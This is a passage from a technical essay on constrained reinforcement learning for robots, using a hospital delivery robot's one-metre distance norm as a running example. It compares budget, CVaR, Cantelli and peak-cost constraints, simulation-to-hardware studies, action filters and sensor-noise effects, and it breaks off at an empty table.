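P(at least one breach) = E[V] ≤ E[N]

So if the undiscounted expected count is at most δ, the probability of any violation is also at most δ. The converse fails, as the second robot shows. It breaks the norm on only 1 per cent of deliveries, but each time it does so for 100 seconds, or 200 steps, so its expected count is 2.

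A hospital that wants at most 1 per cent of deliveries to involve a violation could therefore use a standard algorithm with a budget of 0.01, though this is stricter than necessary. If each close pass lasts two steps, the budget allows a close pass on only one delivery in 200.

Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this result that allows for discounting. With 200 steps and γ at 0.99, a budget meant to cap the probability of violation at 5 per cent guarantees only a cap of 16 per cent. They still used discounted costs in their experiments because these worked better. They also found that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is sparse. The direct constraint gives a run with three breaches the same cost as one with thirty, whereas a count distinguishes them.

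### Limiting the worst episodes

*TRC* (Kim and Oh, 2022) trained robots with a limit on CVaR, the average cost over the worst 12.5 per cent of episodes. In a test on a Jackal, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, the robot hit none in ten runs. When trained with CPO, which limited average cost, it hit an obstacle in four of ten runs. With WCSAC, which also limited CVaR, it hit nothing, but its average reward was −0.6, compared with 12.5 for TRC.

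This is weaker evidence against limiting average violations than it looks. Each method had only ten runs. CPO also exceeded its average limit on the physical robot, where its violation rate was 0.276 per step, eleven times the loosest limit the researchers had tried. So the test mostly shows that CPO's policy transferred poorly from simulation.

TRC also assumes that total cost follows a normal distribution, so it can calculate CVaR from the mean and variance. For our second robot, it estimates about 27 seconds of crowding in the worst 1 per cent of deliveries, but the true figure is 100.

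#### Cantelli's inequality

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, avoid that assumption. Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a limit ℓ. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a mean μ and a variance σ²:

P(C − μ ≥ x) ≤ σ² / (σ² + x²) for any x > 0

Setting x to ℓ − μ and requiring the right-hand side to be at most ε gives

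(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)² with μ ≤ ℓ

With ε at 2 per cent, the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the limit, though about two would be enough if costs were normally distributed. The advantage of this constraint is that the program learns from every episode that has a cost. A method that only counts episodes over the limit has very little to learn from, because at a 2 per cent violation rate a batch of 50 contains about one.

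Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a four-legged "ant" with a limited battery, a point robot among hazards and a small grid with icy squares. Each entry in the table gives the probability of exceeding the cost limit, followed by the reward, over the second half of training. The permitted probability was 2 per cent.

| Task | No constraint | Probability limit (CPO) | CVaR limit (CVaR-CPO) | Cantelli limit (Canary) |
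|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 69.4% / 1,321 | 3.0% / 203 | 3.8% / 123 | 0.2% / 81 |
| Point robot | 51.2% / 69.0 | 6.0% / 12.1 | 1.5% / 6.4 | 1.1% / 4.0 |
| Icy grid | 30.8% / 1.00 | 4.1% / 0.96 | 2.0% / 0.93 | 1.6% / 0.67 |

Canary was the only method whose average was within 2 per cent on all three tasks. It was also the most consistent, although CVaR-CPO matched it on the point robot. On each task, between 87 and 100 per cent of Canary's 30 training runs met the limit. But its reward was 60 per cent lower than CPO's on the ant task and 67 per cent lower with the point robot. Some of this loss was unnecessary, since the ant exceeded its limit only a tenth as often as it was allowed to.

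None of the methods in this comparison limited *average* cost. Tangri and Calliess applied CPO to the probability of exceeding the limit, so their results don't show what a designer would gain or lose by replacing an ordinary budget with Canary.

Canary suits the corridor norm poorly in one respect, because it becomes unstable when most episodes have no cost, which is the outcome a hospital wants. It would help to use a graded cost that starts to rise before the robot is within a metre of anyone. The limit ℓ also has to be above zero, so Canary is better at enforcing "no more than five seconds of crowding in 98 deliveries out of 100" than "no crowding".

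*Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models extreme costs separately and derives a lower probability of exceeding the limit than under a constraint on the average cost.

### Limiting the peak

A peak limit suits norms for which one serious breach matters more than many slight ones. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) shows that it also causes problems for Lagrangian methods. In its example, a machine can stop, for a reward of 4 and no cost, or carry on, for a reward of 8 and a cost of ½, and then choose again. The discount factor is 0.9 and the expected peak cost may be at most 0.4. If the machine must use the same probabilities at every step, its best permitted policy has a 20 per cent chance of stopping each time and earns about 25.7 on average.

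No multiplier λ leads training to that policy, because at every value of λ either always stopping or never stopping scores better. In the earlier example of narrow and wide passes, the correct mix at least tied with the extremes at λ = 3. Here there is no such tie, so a Lagrangian method may not find the best policy. The difficulty arises partly because the machine chooses again at each step. If it made a single random choice at the start, carrying on for the whole episode with probability 0.8, it would earn 64.8 with the same expected peak.

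Mukhopadhyay and colleagues therefore drop the adjustable λ. Each round of training either raises the reward or lowers the peak cost, depending on which is the larger problem. To prepare for differences between simulation and reality, they also vary gravity at random during training and add a safety margin to the estimates.

The average-cost baseline was a Lagrangian method. The first task was to balance a pole on a sliding cart without letting the cart go too far from the centre. The peak-cost method stayed within the limit and earned more reward than the baseline, which went over the limit. When gravity varied more widely in testing, the peak-cost method trained with varying gravity had a peak cost of zero, and the baseline failed. In the second task, a running half-cheetah had to avoid large joint torques. All the methods stayed safe in training, but the peak-cost method trained with varying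 gravity earned less reward than two others that also limited the peak. In testing under altered gravity, it earned the most reward and stayed within the limit.

Part of that advantage probably comes from training with varying gravity, which the baseline didn't have. The peak-cost method also did better than the baseline on the cart without varying gravity, which is fairer evidence for the peak limit itself. Still, it isn't surprising that a method trained to limit total cost exceeded a peak limit. The new method also has a fixed weight, set to 25 for the cart and 30,000 for the half-cheetah, so it needs some of the tuning that constraints were supposed to remove. The tests were all in simulation, and there is no proof yet that training converges.

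### An allowance for wrongdoing

These limits change how much a robot may break a norm and in what pattern. A more basic objection is that a norm doesn't permit a set amount of violation. "Don't pass within a metre of anyone" forbids every close pass. Training, however, looks for the policy with the most reward within the budget. Whenever a close pass saves time, the best policy breaks the norm by design, making as many close passes as the budget allows. Our robot did this when it made one pass in five too close.

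The field's language fits this description. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists "safety consumption" as one interpretation of cost. A robot trained with Saute RL even receives its remaining allowance as an input, so if it nears the laboratory with half a second left, it has an incentive to use that time.

The objection doesn't apply when breaches bring no reward, because the robot then gains nothing by using the budget. Designers can check this by looking at λ at the end of training. If λ has settled at zero, a larger budget would earn the robot no more reward, but a value above zero means the robot is trading compliance for reward.

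*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) sets no allowance for violations. Its agent chooses the option whose worst case, given its beliefs, has the lowest weighted count of violations. In the narrow-pass example, such a robot would always pass widely and earn 7 instead of 7.6, which seems a small loss. But worst-case reasoning can have serious drawbacks in other situations. In one of the paper's examples, an agent accepts a guaranteed violation of weight 1 to avoid a possible violation of weight 2, and would do so however unlikely the second one was.

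#### Setting the budget to zero

Setting d = 0 guarantees compliance only if the robot always has an action that avoids a violation. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) imposes this limit by removing any action that would break the constraint. Our robot can't always avoid a violation, because a visitor can walk up to it while it is standing still. No policy then has an expected cost of exactly zero, so the problem has no solution. False alarms from the sensors can have the same effect.

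A narrower cost can make a budget of zero feasible. Suppose the cost is 1 only when the robot *moves* closer to somebody it has detected within a metre, or moves within a metre of somebody when it could have stopped. The robot can always avoid this cost by stopping in time. A budget of zero is therefore reasonable for norms about what the robot does, but often impossible to meet for norms about what happens around it.

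A policy with "zero violation" may still break the norm. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, defines violation as the amount by which expected cost exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is two close passes per delivery, a policy could make two every time and have zero violation by this definition.

#### Tolerating accidents

Another reply is that the budget represents risk, which no robot can avoid entirely. *Absolutist AI* (2023) observes that even an absolute duty not to kill doesn't settle how much risk of killing is permissible. Forbidding only actions that are certain to kill would allow far too much risk, and forbidding any risk of killing would rule out acceptable risks. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) describes a common solution of forbidding an action only if its probability of breaking a rule exceeds some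 threshold. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) similarly counts a moral constraint as fulfilled as long as the agent is sufficiently unlikely to violate it.

Some breaches are excusable. A robot turning a blind corner at a sensible speed will occasionally find somebody just behind it, and few people would say that it had done wrong. But a robot that sees a nurse, could wait, and squeezes past because it has budget left doesn't have that excuse. An ordinary cost is 1 in both cases, so a budget meant for accidents also permits deliberate breaches. To separate them, the designer would need to set a zero budget for close passes the robot could foresee and avoid, and a small positive budget for the rest.

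Thresholds also have problems. *Absolutist AI* considers rounding very small risks to zero and then always choosing the option with the lowest remaining risk. With a threshold of 1 per cent, a robot choosing between a 5 per cent risk and a 4.9 per cent risk would have to take the second, even if doing so delayed an urgent sample by an hour. *Absolutist AI* calls this kind of result implausibly extreme.

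Small risks also add up. If each encounter has a 1 per cent risk of a close pass, a robot that has 100 independent encounters in a day has a 63 per cent chance of at least one close pass. So each encounter can be permissible while the total risk for the day exceeds any reasonable threshold. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, answer the general form of this objection by grounding moral constraints in the status of individual persons, not of groups. On that view, whether an act is permissible depends on the risk to each person, so the total across a hundred people doesn't make the individual acts wrong.

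The usual cost budget limits the average number of close passes per delivery and ignores who was crowded. Suppose the budget is 0.2 close passes per delivery, and one delivery in five goes past a particular patient. The robot can crowd her every time and nobody else, and still be exactly on budget. A limit for each person, or at least for each part of the route, would prevent this.

#### Separating grave and minor breaches

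Serious and minor breaches can have separate budgets, like the slow and fast close passes discussed earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar distinction for drones: avoiding collisions is a constraint on every state, while keeping battery power in reserve may be a constraint on the whole mission. In the corridor, touching somebody could have a per-state limit, passing within half a metre could have a limit on its probability, and passing between half a metre and a metre away could have an average budget.

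This weakens the objection but doesn't answer it, because the robot may still use its allowance of minor breaches whenever that saves time. It also gives the robot a reason to pass at 51 centimetres. Each additional limit makes it more likely that no policy satisfies them all.

Grave breaches are rare, so checking a limit on them takes a long time. Suppose the hospital allows contact on at most one delivery in 10,000. Even if the robot touches nobody, it needs about 30,000 deliveries to show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets that limit. At 50 deliveries a day, that would take about twenty months.

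## Training in simulation and on physical robots

A robot in constrained training learns which actions violate the norms by trying them, so it commits some violations before it behaves well. If it learns directly on hardware, it bumps into furniture and crowds people. Designers can instead train it in a simulator and then copy the trained policy to a physical robot, a step called sim-to-real transfer. They can also train it in a learned world model, where a neural network predicts what the robot's camera would show after each action, so the violations happen in predicted video.

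### A household robot in simulated homes

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model in simulated homes under a limit on unsafe behavior. They first defined the tasks and what counted as unsafe, then filled the homes with situations in which a robot is likely to behave unsafely. After training the model, they tested it in unfamiliar homes and on tasks it couldn't complete.

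The robot has to find an object somewhere in a home, pick up an object in front of it, or do both. Each attempt lasts at most 600 steps. Five kinds of event have a cost:

- **Corner:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spot:** it hits something that it saw recently but can't see now.
- **Fragile collection:** it disturbs one of a cluster of loose objects.
- **Critical point:** it disturbs something precariously placed, such as a knife on the edge of a table. The simulator finds these objects by giving everything a tiny push and noting what moves.
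- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches anything on a list that includes gas, a handsaw and a grenade.

Each cost is 1 at a step where the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Three of the five costs depend on what happened earlier, such as whether the robot had already seen the chair it hit. Training assigns the whole cost to the last step of the sequence, even if the mistake came earlier.

The algorithm is a form of PPO-Lagrangian. It starts from SPOC, a model that had learned by imitating expert demonstrations. The cost limit is 20 per cent of the cost that the robot reaches when it trains for success alone. For finding an object, the limit is about 2.3 per attempt. Meeting it would make the robot five times safer than an unconstrained one, but this doesn't show that people would find 2.3 accidents per search acceptable.

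The table gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

| Training | Finding | Picking up | Finding and picking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only (SPOC) | 43.0% / 13.5 | 86.0% / 10.3 | 14.0% / 14.0 |
| Reward for success only (FLaRe) | 82.2% / 12.4 | 91.2% / 7.1 | 60.5% / 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty on cost (FLaRe-RS) | 75.0% / 4.8 | 91.8% / 7.5 | 45.0% / 18.2 |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 86.5% / 1.9 | 92.8% / 0.4 | 63.7% / 8.1 |

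The paper reports that SafeVLA's total cost across the three tasks was 83.58 per cent lower than FLaRe's. Averaging the reductions for the three tasks instead gives 87 per cent. Another table lists SafeVLA's cost on the combined task as 8.98 instead of 8.08, which would make the reduction in total cost 82 per cent. The reduction is large whichever figure is right, and success rates rose by about 3 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues also trained robots with several fixed penalties, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the constrained robot.

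The training update adds the five costs together and applies a single λ to the sum, so a reduction in one kind of accident can offset an increase in another. The cost of corner collisions fell from 7.79 per attempt with FLaRe to 0.54, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. These contacts are rare, so the rise may be due to chance. Still, a hospital more concerned about collisions with gas canisters than with door frames would want a separate limit for each.

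The situations in the training homes also mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues used the same algorithm in one-room homes without the planned hazards, the robot's cost for finding objects rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and its success rate fell to 64.5 per cent, both worse than with the fixed penalty. A robot trained under a cost limit can learn to avoid only the violations that occur in its simulator, so our robot would be unprepared for blind corners or wheelchair users if its simulated corridor had none.

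#### How far the safety extends

On tasks that were impossible to complete, FLaRe's average cost was 71.7, partly because the robot kept colliding with the same things. The constrained robot's average cost was 2.2, and it tended to explore for a while and then stop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its safety is largely independent of its success, but their statistics don't quite support this. Its cost and success had a correlation of −0.18, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. They treat it as absent because their significance threshold was 1 per cent.

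Changing the colours, lighting or materials in the homes raised the cost on the object-finding task to between 2.5 and 3.2. These figures all exceed the budget of 2.3 but are far below FLaRe's cost under normal conditions.

The constrained robot also did well on five new categories of accident, such as getting stuck in doorways, which the language model GPT-4 had proposed after analysing unsafe runs. However, the original five costs covered at least 95 per cent of the incidents in each new category, so this is weak evidence that the robot had learned a general idea of safety. In a more informative test, set in simulated hospitals, kitchens and similar places, the constrained robot's cost was 0.4, compared with 3.5 for FLaRe, though both robots succeeded only 32 per cent of the time.

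### Learning from predicted video

*SafeDojo* (2026) moves the trial and error into a world model. The robot arm has to carry objects such as bowls and cartons past an obstacle. The world model is an existing video generator, which the researchers trained further on 1,500 simulated runs for each of four groups of tasks. Half of those runs included a collision.

Given the current picture and the next eight small movements, the world model predicts eight frames of video. One network scores each frame for success. Another estimates the probability of touching the obstacle at each of the eight movements. On runs held out from training, this network distinguished contact from no contact with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97, far above the 0.512 of ShieldVLA's untrained rubric. It had the advantage of training on thousands of labelled runs with the same kinds of task and obstacle.

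The policy generates 16 imagined sequences of movements from the same starting picture. Each sequence gets a reward, which is its average success score, and a cost, which is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Training compares the sequences with one another, so it doesn't need critics. A sequence's reward advantage A_R is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and its cost advantage A_C is calculated the same way from the costs. As in PPO-Lagrangian, training makes the policy more likely to choose sequences with a high combined advantage, here A_R − λA_C.

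The budget of 0.2 limits this cost rather than collisions themselves. A run with one certain contact and no risk at any other step has a cost of 1/16, or about 0.06, which is well within budget. According to the paper, meeting the limit in imagination doesn't establish that the deployed robot meets an ordinary cost budget.

The multiplier λ also has little time to adjust. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, and each one changes λ by 0.05 times the excess cost. The final cost was about 0.1 below budget, and at that level an update lowers λ by 0.005. The starting value therefore matters a lot. On one task, the arm finished without touching the obstacle in 38 per cent of runs when λ started at 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6. Choosing the starting value involves some of the same guesswork as choosing a fixed penalty.

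The researchers then tested seven methods on physical Franka arms, running ten trials of each of five tasks with a box in the way. The table gives the share of trials completed, followed by the share completed without touching the obstacle. The simulated figures are for obstacles placed as they were in training.

| Method | Simulation | Physical arms |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% / 39.0% | 20% / 10% |
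| Imitation plus an action filter (AEGIS) | 32.4% / 28.5% | 18% / 16% |
| Reward for success only (PPO) | 54.1% / 39.9% | 36% / 14% |
| Cost limit (SafeVLA) | 54.3% / 45.0% | 40% / 36% |
| World model, success only (WMPO) | 60.6% / 44.9% | 52% / 18% |
| World model, success only (WoVR) | 50.6% / 37.6% | 66% / 22% |
| World model with cost limit (SafeDojo) | 64.5% / 53.3% | 76% / 70% |

On the physical arms, WoVR completed 33 of 50 trials but touched the box in 22 of them, while SafeDojo completed 38 and touched the box in three. SafeDojo's lead was much smaller in simulation and nearly disappeared when the simulated obstacles were in new positions. In that test, SafeDojo finished safely in 49.6 per cent of runs and SafeVLA in 49.5 per cent. The physical results come from few trials, and the paper includes a caution about them.

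For the physical tasks, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe runs on the robot. The model still learned what a collision looks like from 3,000 simulated collisions. A world model for our corridor would need recordings of robots crowding people and of how those people reacted. Its errors also build up as it predicts further ahead, so it would be less reliable about a close pass late in a long encounter.

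### From the simulator to the robot

A policy that stays within its budget in a simulator can exceed it on hardware, as Kim and Oh's wheeled robot did after training with CPO. Real floors can be more slippery than simulated ones, motors can respond late and sensors can miss things. A common precaution is *domain randomisation*, which randomly varies these conditions during training so that the real ones are likely to fall within the range covered.

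Zhang and colleagues took other precautions for a physical robot with two arms. They tuned the simulator's physics to match the robot's movements, and let the policy choose where the hand should go while a separate controller ran the motors. They also estimated objects' positions from camera images. The robot avoided obstacles while picking things up, but the paper describes this trial without counting successes, as Yao and colleagues did with their outdoor robot. Zhang and colleagues say that extensive testing on physical robots is still needed.

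#### Safe paths and comfortable paths

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy*, separate safety from comfort, similar to the division suggested earlier for our robot. They trained a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to walk among obstacles using a laser scanner. They call a policy *safe* if it never enters an unsafe state, and *comfortable* if it also never leaves a smaller set of states in which people nearby feel at ease.

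Safety is a constraint. The robot must stay at least 0.8 metres from any obstacle, with a budget of zero, and it has similar constraints on joint limits and collisions between its own limbs. To make the robot react before it gets too close, Wang and colleagues borrow the *control barrier function* from control engineering. Let h be the robot's distance from the obstacle minus 0.8 metres. Each action must satisfy

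h(next) ≥ (1 − k) · h(now)

where k is between 0 and 1. If k is 0.25 and the robot is 1.6 metres from a wall, h is 0.8, so the next step may bring it at most 20 centimetres closer. At 1.2 metres the most it may approach is 10 centimetres, and at 0.8 metres it may not approach at all. The cost is the amount by which an action is predicted to break this rule. In the paper's list of constraints, the distance cost is a simpler one, 1 whenever the robot is closer than 0.8 metres.

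Comfort is part of the reward. The robot loses reward for moving or accelerating directly towards an obstacle and gains reward for curving around it. It also gets up to 1.5 points per step for being 1.2 metres from a person, compared with up to 2 for walking at the commanded speed. Training can trade these rewards off against each other, so the resulting policy is not guaranteed to be comfortable in the strict sense that Wang and colleagues define.

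The distance reward could also encourage a robot to stay near people instead of leaving them alone, because the reward peaks at 1.2 metres and falls as the robot moves further away. Our delivery robot might learn to take the route with the most people on it. A reward that stayed constant beyond 1.2 metres would remove this incentive.

The paper reports that the trained policy worked on the physical G1, which avoided both stationary and moving obstacles.

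#### A robot with no reward

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, go further and set the reward to zero. They express the whole task as constraints, each with its own multiplier, and training maximises the weighted sum

λ₁G₁ + λ₂G₂ + … + λ_M G_M

where G_m is positive if constraint m has room to spare and negative if the robot breaks it. Training adjusts each λ, so nobody has to choose the weights.

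Sony's Tachyon 3, a robot with six telescopic legs with wheels, had to stand up from a random pose. It had to finish with its body level and each joint within 0.001 radians or 1 millimetre of its target. While standing up, it had to avoid falling, touching the floor with its body, or swinging a hip faster than 2 radians per second. In simulation, the robot learned to reach the target pose, which it did not learn with any of five hand-written rewards. Ishihara and colleagues report that the policy also worked on the physical robot without further training.

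They don't claim that no reward could work. The comparison isn't quite even, because the five rewards covered only the robot's pose, its movement and whether it fell, while the constraints also covered its tilt, floor contact and swinging legs. Three of the constraints also allow no violations, so their multipliers can never fall, as with a budget of zero.

The idea could still help with the objection that a constrained robot uses up its allowance of violations. Suppose our robot had to deliver 95 per cent of samples within ten minutes and got no reward for being faster. Once it met that requirement and its distance budget, it would gain nothing by crowding another person to save time. But it would also have no reason to crowd fewer people than the budget allowed.

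### Limiting violations during training

Most constrained methods can exceed the budget while the robot is still learning. Mestres and colleagues extend a method called *robust safe gradient flow*, which limits the excess at every update. Let V be the policy's expected cost minus its budget, so that V is above zero when the policy is over budget. As in the account of CPO, let g and b be the directions in which reward and cost increase fastest. The method chooses a direction ξ and takes a step of size h:

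minimise ½‖ξ − g‖² subject to αV + bᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

θ_(k+1) = θ_k + hξ

The method uses the direction that satisfies the constraint and is closest to the one that raises reward fastest. When the policy is under the cost limit, V is negative and the cost may rise, but increasingly slowly as it approaches the limit. When the policy is over the limit, the cost has to fall. The β term leaves room for error because the cost may not change linearly. The designer chooses α, β and h.

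In the example of narrow and wide passes, where the budget is 0.2, we can apply the method directly to the share of narrow passes. With α and β at 1 and h at 0.5, a share that starts at zero rises to 9, 14 and then 17 per cent, while one that starts at 40 per cent falls to 29, 24 and then 22. Both approach 20 per cent without overshooting because the method keeps no running total of past excesses. Above 70 per cent, no direction satisfies the constraint, so the method only lowers cost, regardless of reward.

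#### The bound

A program has to estimate V, g and b from recorded runs, so the policy can go somewhat over budget. With a constant step size, Mestres and colleagues prove that after t updates

V_t ≤ (1 − αh)ᵗ V₀ + [1 − (1 − αh)ᵗ] c

where V₀ is the starting value. If the first policy is within budget, no later policy exceeds the budget by more than c. If it starts over budget, the initial excess shrinks with every update, by half each time in our example. The remaining margin is

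c = ζ + ε + (√n · ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh))

Here ζ is the bias in the cost estimate, ζ′ is the bias in each component of its gradient, and ε is the sampling error. The network has n weights, and L measures how quickly the cost gradient can change. More runs per update reduce ε but not ζ or ζ′. The bound holds over K updates with probability at least 1 − Kδ, where δ is the chance of failure allowed for each update.

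The number of runs needed for each update is at least

2nB² ln(4n/δ) / ε²

where B is the largest value that a single run can give for any component of the cost gradient. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many runs. For a network with 100,000 weights, with B at 1, ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.0001, the formula requires about 440 million runs per update.

#### The humanoid and the drone

Mestres and colleagues trained a simulated Unitree G1 to walk, squat and crawl. Its base had to stay at least 40 centimetres above the floor while it squatted, and its base and head had to stay below 20 centimetres while it crawled. The robot broke these limits much less often than one trained with ordinary PPO. On the squatting task, it earned more reward than CPO and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian, with fewer violations than either. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was set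 to the right value, but that value varied greatly between tasks.

The other robot was a Crazyflie, a small drone that had to reach a changing target among obstacles, some of which flew straight at it. In simulation, it earned about as much reward as a drone trained with PPO and penalties, but committed fewer violations. Larger penalties made PPO unstable, though the researchers acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

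Both policies then ran on the physical robots without further training. The G1 performed the movements, and the drone avoided two approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These demonstrations show that the policies can transfer, but they don't give a violation rate on hardware.

The experiments also did not meet the conditions of the proof. Mestres and colleagues say they used fewer runs and larger steps than the proof requires. Their estimates came from PPO and learned critics, which introduce biases that nobody has tightly bounded. In the crawling task, the height limit itself changed during training, from 30 centimetres to 20. The low violation rates are therefore experimental results that the proof does not guarantee. The bound would be most valuable for learning on physical robots, where collecting enough runs is also hardest.

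### Learning on the physical robot

A robot that doesn't know where a limit lies can't find it without risking a violation. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether people want one metre of space or sixty centimetres. As long as it stays more than a metre away, its records look the same in both cases. To find out, it has to pass closer, for example at eighty centimetres, which breaks the norm if people want a metre. Otherwise it has to keep a metre away forever, which may make it needlessly slow.

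Prior knowledge can make the violations milder. If the robot knows that closer is never better, it can start from two metres and come five centimetres closer on each pass. It then finds the one-metre limit after 21 passes, and only the last is too close, by five centimetres. Repeatedly halving the uncertain range between zero and two metres takes only about six passes, but five of them are too close, including one at fifty centimetres. Even the cautious search relies on the first person the robot crowds to reveal the limit.

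A neural network that starts from scratch does far worse than either search. Even SafeVLA, whose robot had already learned from demonstrations, usually needed about a million steps to bring its cost below the limit. If the cost fell steadily from SPOC's 13.5 per attempt to 2.3, and each attempt took 600 steps, the robot would have accumulated a cost of about 13,000 by then, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a hospital ward.

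None of the robots trained by Zhang, Wang, Ishihara, Mestres and their colleagues learned by trial and error on hardware, and neither did the arms in *SafeDojo*. The physical tests therefore measure how a finished policy behaves, and it is still unknown how many violations training on hardware would cause.

#### Reducing the risk

Training in simulation first can reduce violations on hardware, because the robot starts there with a policy that already avoids most of them. People can also write limits they already know, such as a maximum speed or a minimum distance, into the robot's control software so that the robot doesn't have to discover them. This only covers hazards that people have thought of.

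A shield, or action filter, checks each action before the robot carries it out. Many filters use the same barrier rule as Wang and colleagues, but they change the action instead of assigning it a cost. Suppose our robot is 1.4 metres from a nurse, with a minimum distance of one metre and k at 0.25. If the policy outputs a movement of 25 centimetres towards the nurse, the filter shortens it to 10 centimetres.

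The filter protects people during and after training. But if the nurse walks towards the robot and covers half a metre in the same step, the robot would have to back away by 40 centimetres to satisfy the rule, and there may be a wall behind it. A filter can also prevent learning. If blocked actions carry no penalty, training doesn't discourage the policy from proposing them, and the robot will behave badly if somebody removes the filter. A small penalty for each blocked action would help.

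*SafeDojo* tests a filter of this kind, AEGIS, on simulated and physical arms. When the simulated obstacles were placed as in training, AEGIS raised the average share of runs without a collision from 64 to 82 per cent, the best of the seven methods, but cut the share of completed tasks from 52 to 32 per cent. On the physical arms, the filtered robot completed 9 of 50 trials and touched the box in one of them. Without the filter, the same policy completed 10 and touched the box in five. Neither version completed any block-stacking trials.

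These numbers are too small to show how well filters work on hardware in general. They do suggest a weakness in filters, which correct single movements but can't teach the policy a better route. A filter may push the arm into positions that never appeared in the demonstrations, so the policy hasn't learned how to continue from them. The paper also points out that such filters need accurate geometry and camera calibration. If a filter's estimate of the nurse's position is wrong, it will keep the robot away from the wrong part of the floor.

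### Mostly collisions

The costs in these studies mainly concern collisions, joint limits and falls. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which has the same focus, checked 24 existing vision-language-action policies for unsafe behaviour that ordinary success rates do not show. The 15 policies that succeeded in over 90 per cent of tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18 to 28 per cent of runs. In simulated kitchens, 38 to 56 per cent of *successful* runs broke at least one safety condition.

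Fan and colleagues' eight conditions cover contact forces, disturbed objects, tilted or slipping objects, joint torque and collisions between parts of the arm. The 200-newton limit on contact force comes from a standard for contact between robots and people, but the scenes contain no people. Fan and colleagues say that checking how close a robot comes to people would require additional measurements.

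The method includes a set of rules that would be useful for norms. They switch off conditions that a task requires the robot to break, such as the limit on tilt when it puts a bottle in a wine rack. Letting our robot pass closer to people when it carries an emergency drug is the same kind of exception. However, the condition stays off for the whole run, so the program can miss a careless tilt on the way to the rack. For the same reason, an exception for emergency drugs should end when the robot hands over the drug.

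Wang and colleagues' 0.8-metre limit comes closest to our one-metre norm, but it applies to walls and patients alike. Their only rule specifically about distance from people is in the reward. None of these robots had a constraint about who goes first through a door or about blocking somebody's way. Such constraints are harder to train in simulation. A simulator can compute from geometry whether a gripper has touched a box, but somebody has to find out from patients whether they mind a robot passing at ninety centimetres before that can be simulated.

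## How sensor noise corrupts the cost

After a hospital has settled on a distance, its robot still has to measure it. Constrained training treats the cost of each step as accurate, but on a physical robot the cost comes from sensor readings, which can be wrong.

### Where the error enters

A sensor error, such as placing a nurse 20 centimetres further away than she is, can affect the policy's observations, the cost used in training, or the monitor that checks the robot in service. The consequences are quite different in each case.

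When only the policy's input is wrong, the robot aims for a metre but passes at 80 centimetres. Training still records the breach, so the robot can learn to leave a bigger gap. When only the training cost is wrong, the robot learns that passing at 80 centimetres carries no penalty, and it will keep doing so even if it later gets a perfect sensor. When only the monitor is wrong, the robot behaves as before, but the hospital's log shows fewer close passes than there were.

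Simulated experiments mostly avoid errors in the cost, because the simulator usually computes it from the true state. In the speed tasks of Safety-Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, the cost is 1 whenever the robot's velocity is above a threshold. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses these tasks and adds random noise to every action to make conditions more realistic, but the cost still depends on the robot's true speed in the simulator.

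A physical robot has to compute the cost from its own sensors, and the policy, the cost and the monitor often use the same camera, so they share its errors. Suppose a robot must stay 1 metre from people. If its sensor reads 20 centimetres too far, the robot passes people at 80 centimetres, but the computed cost is zero and the monitor records no violations. More training doesn't help, because every new pass contains the same error. Somebody would have to check the distance independently, for example with marks on the floor. If the sensor reads 20 centimetres too near, the robot keeps 1.2 metres away, which doesn't bother people but may leave it stuck in a narrow corridor.

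### Noise that averages out

Random errors seem less harmful than a constant one, since they are too high as often as they are too low. They do cancel out if they are simply added to the cost. With c for the true cost and n for noise that averages zero,

E[c + n] = E[c] + E[n] = E[c]

so the average over many steps is right, and training only has to cope with more scatter.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a test of this kind, which used the reward instead of a cost. A simulated half-cheetah trained with zero-mean noise in its reward did slightly better than one trained without it when both later ran without noise. Zero-mean noise in a trained policy's observations caused consistently high losses. The test covered only one task and two noise levels, so the improvement may not mean much, but it is consistent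 with the arithmetic.

### Noise that passes through a threshold

With a yes/no cost, the noise affects the distance before the program compares it with one metre:

cost = 1 if x + n < 1, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the true distance in metres. If n follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the chance of a recorded breach is

P(recorded breach) = Φ((1 − x) / 0.1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. At 1.05 metres this is Φ(−0.5), or 31 per cent, although the robot is keeping the norm.

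| True distance | Correct cost | Average recorded cost |
|---|---|---|
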